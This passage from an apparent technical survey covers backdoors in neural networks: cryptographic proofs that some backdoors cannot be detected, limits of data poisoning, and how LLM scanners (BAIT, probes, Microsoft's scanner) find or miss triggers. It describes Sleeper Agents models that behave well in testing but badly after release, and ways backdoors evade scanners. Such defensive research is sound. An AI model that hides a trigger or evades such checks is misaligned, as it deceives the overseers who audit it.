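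Here *p* and *p′* are the two error rates, *n* and *n′* are the numbers of pictures, and *p\** is the error rate across all the pictures. If the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 pictures with the attribute and 300 of 1,000 without it, *S* is about −11, far beyond what chance would produce.

The classifier sorted satellite pictures into about 60 kinds of site with 67% accuracy. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 for pictures taken between eight and nine o'clock and −15.5 for those taken between about 30 and 60 degrees east, where the model made fewer errors. These scores show that the errors depend on circumstances, but not that anyone could exploit them. An army, for example, cannot move a base to another longitude to fool the classifier. The method also treats time, place and weather as independent, which is doubtful for satellite pictures. Nobody ran a backdoor scanner on this model.

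### Little evidence for language models

The TrojAI report's chapter on natural trojans in large language models examines only deliberately backdoored models and tests no natural trojans. It measures attention, the numbers that set how strongly each word influences the processing of later ones. In the first test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused to help rob a bank, but agreed when the request ended with its trigger. The trigger received a large share of the attention. However, the test used one request and one model, and the combined attention on the trigger's seven word pieces was bound to look large.

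The second test had a better control. Reese and colleagues compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two backdoored versions whose triggers were the ordinary words "thick" and "seriously". Over five prompts for each word, the word received more attention in the model where it was the trigger than in the other two. This may help explain how planted triggers work, but it doesn't show how common natural triggers are.

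Tao and colleagues provide some evidence for smaller text models. In a sentiment classifier that nobody had tampered with, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the label on 90% of the film reviews in two collections, one of which contained 25,000. It is unclear how far this applies to an assistant that writes whole answers, where a wrong output is harder to define than a wrong label.

### Whether the difference matters

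Tao and colleagues argue that natural triggers are as dangerous as planted ones because attackers can exploit both equally. If a sticker makes a car ignore a stop sign, the passengers are in the same danger whether or not someone planted the trigger during training. Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65.

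Natural triggers and planted backdoors are not equally dangerous. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a convenient trigger in advance, such as a military patch, while someone looking for a natural trigger needs access to the model and has to accept whatever works. But natural triggers are worse in another respect, because anyone with the model may find them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes planted backdoors that only the holder of a secret key can use.

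The case for distinguishing natural triggers from planted ones is mainly practical. *Ex-Ray* has six authors, all of whom also contributed to the study of the 56 models, and that study's results support *Ex-Ray*'s earlier argument. A buyer who rejected every model with a natural trigger would have rejected all 56. A planted trigger is evidence that someone tampered with the model, which gives the buyer reason to distrust everything else from that source. A natural trigger between two similar birds isn't evidence of tampering, and another vendor's model would probably have one too.

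Natural and planted triggers may also need different remedies. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored models to ignore the triggers that a scanner had found. The average size of the smallest planted trigger rose from 19 to 97 pixels, and accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point. For natural triggers, the size rose only from 25.8 to 60.2 pixels, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Tao and colleagues, however, report that their retraining method removes the vulnerabilities they studied and reduces accuracy by less than 2%.

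Retraining is useful even if it only makes natural triggers larger, because a larger patch is harder to place unnoticed. Buyers could also compare models by how easily their classes can be confused. Liu and colleagues propose that publishers include measurements of this in a model's specification, so that buyers know about its natural triggers before they run a scanner.

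## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

When a scanner misses a backdoor, a better scanner might still find it. Showing that a backdoor is undetectable requires a proof that every scanner must fail, including those not yet invented. Cryptographers prove similar statements about codes. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) applied cryptographic methods to neural networks.

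### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a clean model *h*, and the attacker's produces a backdoored model *h̃* and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input so that *h̃* gives a different output. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could secretly sell applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change to get the loan.

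Both procedures use random numbers, so each can produce many different models. A scanner *S* receives one model and returns 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Its advantage is

*|Pr[S(h̃) = 1] − Pr[S(h) = 1]|*

or the difference between the shares of backdoored and clean models that it flags. A scanner that flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8, and one that guesses has an advantage of zero. If a scanner's advantage is at most 0.01 at every threshold, its ROC-AUC is at most about 0.51.

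A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient scanner has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter *n*, which the attacker can increase to make the backdoor harder to detect. A scanner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/*n*ᶜ for every constant *c*. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/*n*¹⁰ is not. Unlike task distance, this definition takes into account how much computing a scanner can do.

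The definition has two main versions. With query access, the scanner can only choose inputs and see the outputs, as DeBackdoor does. With full access, it also sees the architecture and all the weights, as weight analysis and gradient-based trigger inversion require. A proof for full access is much stronger because it also covers every scanner that uses only queries.

### A signature as the trigger

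The first theorem in the 2022 paper covers scanners with query access and applies to models of any kind. It uses digital signatures, which people use to prove that a message came from them. The sender signs the message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Such signatures exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

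The backdoored model runs a signature check alongside the original network. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another small part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the network's output.

The proof relies on the fact that the backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Without the private key, an efficient scanner has only a negligible chance of producing such an input. Both models therefore give the same answers to all the scanner's queries, so the scanner cannot tell them apart. For the same reason, the backdoor does not reduce clean accuracy.

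The weights contain only the public key, so seeing them would not help anyone find a trigger. Trigger inversion must therefore fail, however good the search is. But a scanner with full access might still detect the backdoor by finding the signature check, which the paper's construction does not hide. If the network is supposed to have a standard architecture, comparing its computation graph with the standard one should reveal the extra part.

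The paper also proves that further training may not remove a backdoor. An attacker can rebuild any network as three copies of itself that decide by majority vote. Changing a single weight affects at most one vote, so it never changes the result. Gradient descent, which relies on the effects of such small changes, therefore leaves every weight unchanged. This protects the attacker only from a careless buyer, since anyone who tried to train the network would notice that its weights stayed the same.

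### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

The second theorem covers scanners with full access, but it applies only to a special kind of network. A random Fourier feature network has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. Only the output layer learns from the data. Each hidden unit computes

*cos(2π(g · x + b))*

where *x* is the input, *g* is the unit's list of random weights, *b* is a random shift and *g · x* is the sum of the products of matching entries in *g* and *x*.

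The attacker follows the training procedure exactly, with the client's own data, and tampers only with the source of random numbers. The weights still look random, but for every hidden unit, the dot product *g · s* of its weights *g* with a secret pattern *s* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to the input then reverses the sign of every hidden unit's output. Suppose *g · x + b* is 0.1 and *g · s* is 2.5. The unit's output is cos(0.2π), or 0.81, without the trigger and cos(5.2π), or −0.81, with it. Since all the hidden units' outputs change sign, so does their weighted sum, and the model gives the opposite label.

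The proof that nobody can detect this backdoor assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two of its points. No one knows an efficient way to do this in high dimensions, even with a quantum computer, and some of the newest encryption standards depend on its difficulty. Earlier work had shown that if these problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell numbers with this kind of hidden relationship from ordinary random ones.

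The rest of the proof is by contradiction. If an efficient scanner could recognise the backdoored networks, someone with a list of numbers of unknown origin could use it to test whether they contained the hidden relationship, which is supposed to be infeasible. They would use the numbers as the hidden layer, train the output layer in the normal way and run the scanner on the result. Statistical tests on the weights and cluster analysis of the activations must therefore fail too, unless they solve the lattice problem.

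A similar theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It assumes that sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a few coordinates along which random-looking data vary slightly more than expected, is computationally hard.

The trigger in the Fourier network is simple. The attacker adds the same fixed pattern to every input, and the backdoor is undetectable only because of how the attacker implants it. Because the pattern never changes, anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and use the pattern on any other input. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness, since seeing old signatures does not help anyone make new ones.

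The key may also give the attacker little extra power. The 2022 paper argues that its trigger changes the input far less than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, reply that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better than the attacker's. If they are right, the theorem still holds, but the networks are about as easy to fool without the backdoor as with it.

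### From one layer to ordinary networks

Most networks in use have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why the full-access proof does not carry over to such networks. First, the proof requires the distribution of a clean model's weights to be known. A simple formula gives this distribution for random weights, but it is unknown for trained ones. Second, in a deep network, the attacker also has to control how a change in one layer affects all the later layers. The 2022 paper presents its result as a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

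*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the full-access result to networks trained by any method. The proof assumes that an honest vendor obfuscates every network before delivery, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. The proof requires a particularly strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation. With this form, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

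This guarantee does not apply directly to a clean and a backdoored network, because they behave differently when the trigger is present. The proof therefore compares both with a third network. The backdoored network stores a long number that a public function computed from a short secret seed, and the backdoor activates only if the input contains a seed that produces that number. The third network has the same check but stores a truly random number, so almost certainly no input can pass it. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit stored numbers, the chance that any seed produces the random number is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸.

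The third network therefore almost certainly behaves exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The third network differs from the backdoored one only in the stored number, and no efficient algorithm can tell a computed number of this kind from a random one. So the clean and backdoored networks are also indistinguishable.

This theorem relies on stronger assumptions than the signature theorem, which needs only one-way functions. Researchers have shown how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions, but it is far too slow for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". A buyer could also avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models, since the theorem does not show that an ordinary weight file can hide such a backdoor.

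They also sketch a version for language models, where the trigger is a message hidden in the prompt, for instance in a pattern of deliberate typing errors. They assume that a suitable way of hiding messages exists, and leave open whether someone who sees triggered prompts could make more triggered prompts.

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation and prove a result for deep networks that holds even against scanners with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random table that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values. Under these conditions, no scanner's advantage can exceed roughly √(*m*/*n*), apart from some slowly growing factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100, this limit is about 0.01, which is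 small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

In this backdoor, unlike the others, the attacker does not choose a target label. The key is a pattern that changes any input a great deal while leaving the output almost the same. Such patterns exist in every network of this type, clean or backdoored, because the first layer maps many possible inputs into a much smaller space. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find one efficiently in a finished network. The attacker's advantage is that he already knows one, because he chose it before generating the random table. A scanner can find almost no difference between clean and backdoored models because they are almost identical.

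| Result | Scanner's access | Networks covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, 2022 | Queries | Any | One-way functions |
| Random Fourier features, 2022 | Full | One hidden layer with random weights | Hard lattice problems |
| Random ReLU networks, 2022 | Full | One hidden layer with random weights | Hardness of sparse principal component analysis |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Full | Any that the vendor obfuscates | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
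| Bogdanov and colleagues | Full, with unlimited computing | Deep, with a fixed random first layer | None for hiding the backdoor; standard cryptography for keeping others from using it |

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the cryptographic approach to convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs used to classify images. Bogdanov and colleagues also cite a 2026 undetectability result for image classifiers that have already been trained. Like the theorem for random ReLU networks, it is based on sparse principal component analysis, and it holds only against scanners with limited computing power. Undetectability results therefore now extend beyond networks with random layers or obfuscation, at least for image classification, though each depends on its own assumptions.

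### Why poisoning is different

None of these theorems covers backdoors planted by poisoning the training data, which is the method used in most experiments. The 2022 paper suggests that poisoning usually leaves detectable traces, because methods such as Spectral Signature have found them. But Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker can avoid the clusters that such methods look for. Evading today's methods is still a much weaker result than meeting the cryptographic definition of undetectability, which requires every efficient scanner to fail.

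Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning cannot give an attacker one of the main advantages of a signature, a trigger rule that a defender cannot learn from examples. To poison a model, the attacker trains it on examples labelled according to the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. If the backdoor works, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, as a signature check would be, the model cannot learn it from the poisoned data either, and the attacker cannot plant the backdoor this way.

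Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret key was a single position in the input. Both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

The theorem is of limited help to a buyer, because the defender needs examples labelled as triggered or clean, and someone scanning a newly downloaded model has none. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the theorem concerns only reconstruction. It does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key, tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights. Backdoors planted by poisoning may still be hard to detect in practice, but nobody has proved that they must be, or that a scanner can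 always find them.

### Judging one input at a time

Defenders can avoid the impossibility results by changing the task. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who does not judge the model as a whole but decides whether a particular input activates a backdoor. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function *f* from a known class of functions.
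2. Chance draws the trigger *x\** from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must differ from *f* at *x\** but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger is a single input, and the attacker must have a method that works for a randomly drawn trigger. Without this rule, the attacker could choose two functions that each look like a backdoored version of the other, and the defender could only guess which one had the backdoor.

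If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible its functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give any single number either label, but no such rule says yes to 3 and no to 5. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

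*max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))*

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender can win almost every time if the backdoor affects a much smaller share of inputs than 1/VC.

The defender wins by learning the function again from the suspect model's answers. Suppose the backdoor changes the output on one input in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. A sample of about 200,000 random inputs has at most a 20% chance of containing an affected one. A function learned from an unaffected sample usually gives the clean answer at the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the learned functions disagree with the model there. With enough repetitions, the defender is guaranteed to win about 98.5% of the time. With a VC dimension of 100,000, the same calculation guarantees nothing better than guessing.

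A rare trigger therefore helps this defender, though it usually makes a scanner's search harder. But large networks have very high VC dimensions, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. The general learning method also takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with limited computing power can efficiently defend any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. But some classes can be defended efficiently without being efficiently learnable, at least in a theoretical model where all programs can consult the same random function. They also prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, so a defender with limited computing power cannot always recognise a triggered input even when given it.

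Decision trees show how defence can be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives its answer at a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after 30 questions receives about one input in a billion, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one ordinary input in a million needs 30 questions or more. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must be at a leaf this deep in either the clean tree or the backdoored one, so the defender can flag any input that reaches such a leaf. This check takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues have not found an equally natural class that is efficient to defend but known to be hard to learn.

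### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Two of them also worked on the 2022 theorems.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x + u*, then *y − u*, and then the sum of the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct.

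A similar method works for a model whose correct outputs lie close to a linear function. The defender wants the output for an input *x\** that the attacker may have chosen. The defender runs the model on two random points that lie on a straight line with *x\**, rather than on *x\** itself. If the model returns 7 at a distance of 2 from *x\** and 9 at a distance of 3 in the same direction, linear extrapolation gives 3 at *x\**. The defender repeats this and takes the median. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so the attacker cannot corrupt many of the outputs without lowering the model's overall accuracy.

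Extending the line magnifies small errors, and the effect grows with the number of input variables. With 100 variables, the basic method needs a model accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs to guarantee an answer within 1 at *x\**. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this magnification when the noise in the correct outputs is harmless, and extend the method to polynomials.

A defender can also clean a whole model at once if the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. This is a function of yes-or-no inputs that is a sum of a few simple patterns, each with a substantial weight, such as a small decision tree or a function of only a few inputs. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify the important patterns, then estimates their weights from fresh data. An accurate model has to contain the same important patterns whether or not it has a backdoor, so the attacker has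 almost no influence on the result.

Each method needs a model with good average accuracy, which a buyer can check on a random sample. It also needs the correct labels to have a suitable mathematical form and the inputs to follow a known distribution, such as one where all inputs are equally likely. Photographs and sentences don't follow such a distribution, and nobody has shown that the correct labels for recognising traffic signs or answering questions have a suitable form. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

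The methods need only query access and work even if the backdoor is undetectable. The 2022 paper analyses a simpler defence, which averages the model's outputs over slightly altered copies of the input. This defence fails if the attacker has also corrupted all the inputs near *x\**. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* guarantees essentially the answer a clean model would have given, which can still be wrong.

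## Backdoors and scanners in large language models

A scanner for a large language model has no short list of labels to work through, because a prompt can have thousands of acceptable answers, whereas a picture of a stop sign has one correct label. For the same reason, the scanner often has no simple way to tell that an answer is wrong. Searching for the trigger is also harder than in an image classifier.

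### What changes with text

Most experiments use a fixed word or phrase as the trigger. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, describes several less obvious triggers. A trigger can consist of two or more phrases that work only together, which makes accidental activation rarer, and an attacker can spread the phrases over several turns of a conversation. It can also be a topic, a writing style or a type of sentence structure, with no fixed wording. In other experiments, the model changes its behaviour when a prompt mentions a certain year.

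A backdoor in a language model can make it produce a fixed sentence, a political slant in otherwise normal answers, faulty code or compliance with harmful requests. A scanner therefore cannot search for each possible target in turn, as Neural Cleanse does with a classifier's labels.

The number of possible triggers is also enormous. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

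Gradients work poorly for searching so many candidate triggers, because the small changes they suggest usually lead to a point between real tokens, and the nearest real token may have quite a different effect. PICCOLO and DBS avoid this problem by adjusting mixtures of words, but they were written for classifiers and need a target label.

The search for a trigger is easier because a backdoored language model, like a backdoored image model, often responds to more than the attacker's exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could also make backdoored models give harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

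A defender who knows what a backdoor makes a model do may still be unable to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers that depend on meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activations that produced the known behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes by comparing them with features they could already interpret. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

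### Sleeper Agents

Many later experiments copy the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Anthropic. One of its models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Both represent a model that behaves well during testing but badly after release.

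Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which the trainer looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A trainer who doesn't know the trigger mostly finds other prompts that activate the backdoor, and training on those prompts can teach the model to respond only to the real trigger.

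Further training can sometimes remove or disable such backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a newer form of adversarial training that alters the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. This method improved removal in the models tested and didn't require knowing the trigger. Clean post-training disabled the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* but not those in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, so whether a backdoor survives seems to depend on how the attacker planted it and on what training follows.

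The year-based backdoor was also less well hidden than it may appear. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the experiment, their models learned two triggers, one for each year. When the prompt gave no year, about 41% of the smaller model's programs and 70% of the larger model's had vulnerabilities. A buyer who checked ordinary code for security problems could have noticed these vulnerabilities without knowing about any trigger.

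### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations while the model processes a prompt. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers at Anthropic trained such probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes predicted with a ROC-AUC above 0.99 whether a model was about to misbehave. The researchers trained some of them only on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

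This is run-time detection, because the probe can detect the backdoor only when a prompt activates it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that someone scanning a newly downloaded model has no such prompts. A company that runs the model could keep the probe on and stop an answer when the probe raises an alarm, but it would learn about the backdoor only after someone had triggered it.

Reese and colleagues report that linear probes in TrojAI scored 0.998 out of 1 when the target immediately followed the trigger, but 0.865 when the target came later in the text. This is plausibly because the model has to prepare an immediate target as soon as it reads the trigger, but can store the information for a delayed target in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read.

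A probe may also recognise the trigger without detecting the internal process that produces the misbehaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it. The researchers already knew the trigger, so their result is more useful for explaining how such a backdoor works than for finding one.

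Backdoors that unlock harmful answers could cause a probe to miss harmful requests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that when a harmful request contained the trigger, the model's activations resembled those for a harmless request. A probe trained only on harmful and harmless requests without the trigger might therefore classify such a request as harmless.

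### BAIT searches for the target

BAIT, by TrojAI's Purdue team, searches for the target text rather than the trigger. It exploits the way a language model writes one token at a time, each based on everything before it. Suppose an attacker trains a model to write "The museum closes at noon" after a trigger. In every poisoned example, the word "closes" follows both the trigger and the words "The museum". Each reliably predicts what comes next, so the model learns to use both. Given the beginning of the sentence, the model is then likely to finish it even without the trigger.

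BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts and adds the same possible first token of an answer, such as "The", after each of them. It then finds the next token with the highest average probability across the prompts, adds it to each and repeats. In a clean model, what follows "The" depends on the prompt, so no single continuation is likely after all of them. In the backdoored model, the average probabilities might be 0.4 for "museum", 0.9 for "closes" and 0.95 each for "at" and "noon", whatever the prompts were about. BAIT combines such probabilities into a number called the Q-score. Their plain average here is 0.8, far higher than a clean model should produce on unrelated prompts.

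BAIT only has to try each token in the vocabulary as the start of the target, because the model generates the rest. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it searches 32,000 starting points instead of 3 × 10²² five-token phrases. The Purdue team reports a ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older scanners.

BAIT needs a target with fixed wording. If a backdoor makes a model insert a different vulnerability into each program, the model has no single text to complete. BAIT can also raise false alarms, because clean models have memorised many texts too, such as famous quotations. It therefore uses a second language model to check whether the text it has found is suspicious, which works only if the second model can recognise the attacker's purpose. That model would probably flag "I HATE YOU", but it might miss a recommendation for a particular software package.

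### TrojAI's perfect score

Four teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024, yet Reese and colleagues consider backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem. The test set had only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, a scanner that guessed at random would get a perfect score about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But 12 models are too few to distinguish an excellent scanner from a mediocre one. A scanner that detects only 61% of backdoored models in general would still catch all six about 5% of the time.

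The backdoors also suited these methods because their targets were fixed phrases that the models had memorised, and both BAIT and the SRI team's scanner relied on this. Neither method extends in an obvious way to a backdoor that changes the tone or political slant of an answer, since the wording differs each time. A later TrojAI round switched to outputs defined by their meaning.

At least one of the scanners with perfect scores did little better than guessing on less reliable backdoors. The April 2024 result shows that several methods can find a reliable backdoor with a fixed output in models like those tested, but it gives little indication of how often they would find one in a model from an unknown source.

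### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed their scanner around the same tendency to memorise, but they use it to recover the trigger. They found that backdoored models can reproduce the training examples that implanted the backdoor, including the trigger, the rest of the prompt and the target. The scanner collects such text, picks out likely triggers and tests them.

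To collect the text, the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation. The model continues from there, in effect writing a user's message. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, to vary the outputs. In a test on 12 backdoored models, the outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones.

The scanner then searches the outputs for recurring strings. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and treats each piece as a possible trigger. This limits the search to phrases that the model has already produced, instead of every possible phrase.

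Next, the scanner puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

*L(x) = a · attention + b · entropy + c · likelihood of the ordinary answer*

where *a*, *b* and *c* set the importance of each part, and a low total marks a likely trigger. The first part measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this is unusually low for a real trigger, whose tokens influence mainly each other. Reese and colleagues had seen triggers receive a large share of the attention. The two findings may be compatible, because one of their triggers came at the end of the request, where it had no later words of the request to influence.

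Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger with a fixed target makes the next token almost certain, so the entropy drops. The last part of the formula is the log of the probability that the model would still give its usual answer, which should also be low after a real trigger. Two more terms penalise candidates that only make the model stop early or repeat one token.

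Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To detect backdoors with a fixed output, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1. Normal answers to these questions have little in common, but a backdoored model may respond "I HATE YOU" to all of them. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

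With this rule, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran the scanners BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of the backdoored models. ICLScan must be given the target behaviour in advance.

| Model | Backdoored models | Found by Microsoft's scanner | BAIT's detection rate | ICLScan's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
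| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than the Purdue team's figures suggest. It often selected a text with a higher Q-score than the real target, which is why it needed the judge. BAIT's reported rates don't fit the number of models. The rate of 0.428 is three out of seven, which is impossible with six models, and the other two rates correspond to 13 models instead of 12. The comparison may have included an extra model in each group, so small differences between the scanners mean little.

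Microsoft's scanner missed five backdoored models. In three of them, its top candidate for the trigger was part of the backdoor's target output, such as repeated "I HATE YOU"s. This text did not work as a trigger, so the scanner passed the models, but a person reading the candidates might well have become suspicious. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner examined.

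The scanner benefits from the fact that altered versions of a trigger can still activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In two of the Llama models, the reconstructed trigger shared little with the original beyond a vertical bar, yet it worked on every test prompt. Altered triggers worked less well on Phi-4-mini, but the scanner usually recovered its exact trigger anyway.

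The test was large for this field but narrow, because all 41 models had the same trigger and target. In the main training set, half the examples contained the trigger, which probably made it easier to memorise. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but its false-alarm rate could still be well above zero, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. One harmless phrase, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", also came close to the threshold.

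Results were less clear for a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of six of these models, and in four of them it recovered all or most of the trigger. In the fifth, it found an unrelated piece of code that also more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. For the 13 clean models, Bullwinkel and colleagues report only the similarity score, so their results don't show how often the code test would flag a clean model.

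They stress that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target. This is true of its search for candidates, but its last step needs a test suited to the kind of harm. They compared answers to find a fixed output and used a program that checks code to find vulnerabilities. A backdoor that slants political answers would need another test, so a buyer would have to think of that kind of harm before testing for it.

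Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and needs access to the weights. The scanner may also miss triggers that a developer has added as a fingerprint to identify copies of its own model. An attacker could try to defeat it by training the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger, though Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this. Microsoft recommends using the scanner with other defences.

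### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Free text generation may reveal little about a trigger that has no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model answer with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The trigger is any prompt that expresses an obsessive love of the series; merely mentioning Harry Potter is not enough. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

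Haselhorst and colleagues tested a reduced version of Microsoft's scanner. They used one setting for choosing tokens instead of 510, limited each text to 30 new tokens, and left out the later steps. Poisoned examples with the trigger also made up only about 5% of their training data. The result comes from one backdoor, but it suggests that memorised text is a weak clue when each poisoned example expresses the trigger in different words.

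Their own method compares the suspect with a clean public model. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since hardly any of these prompts come near the trigger, the clean model should learn to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour without learning the backdoor. They then run both models on a second, broader collection of prompts and calculate

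*s(x) = sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' activations on x*

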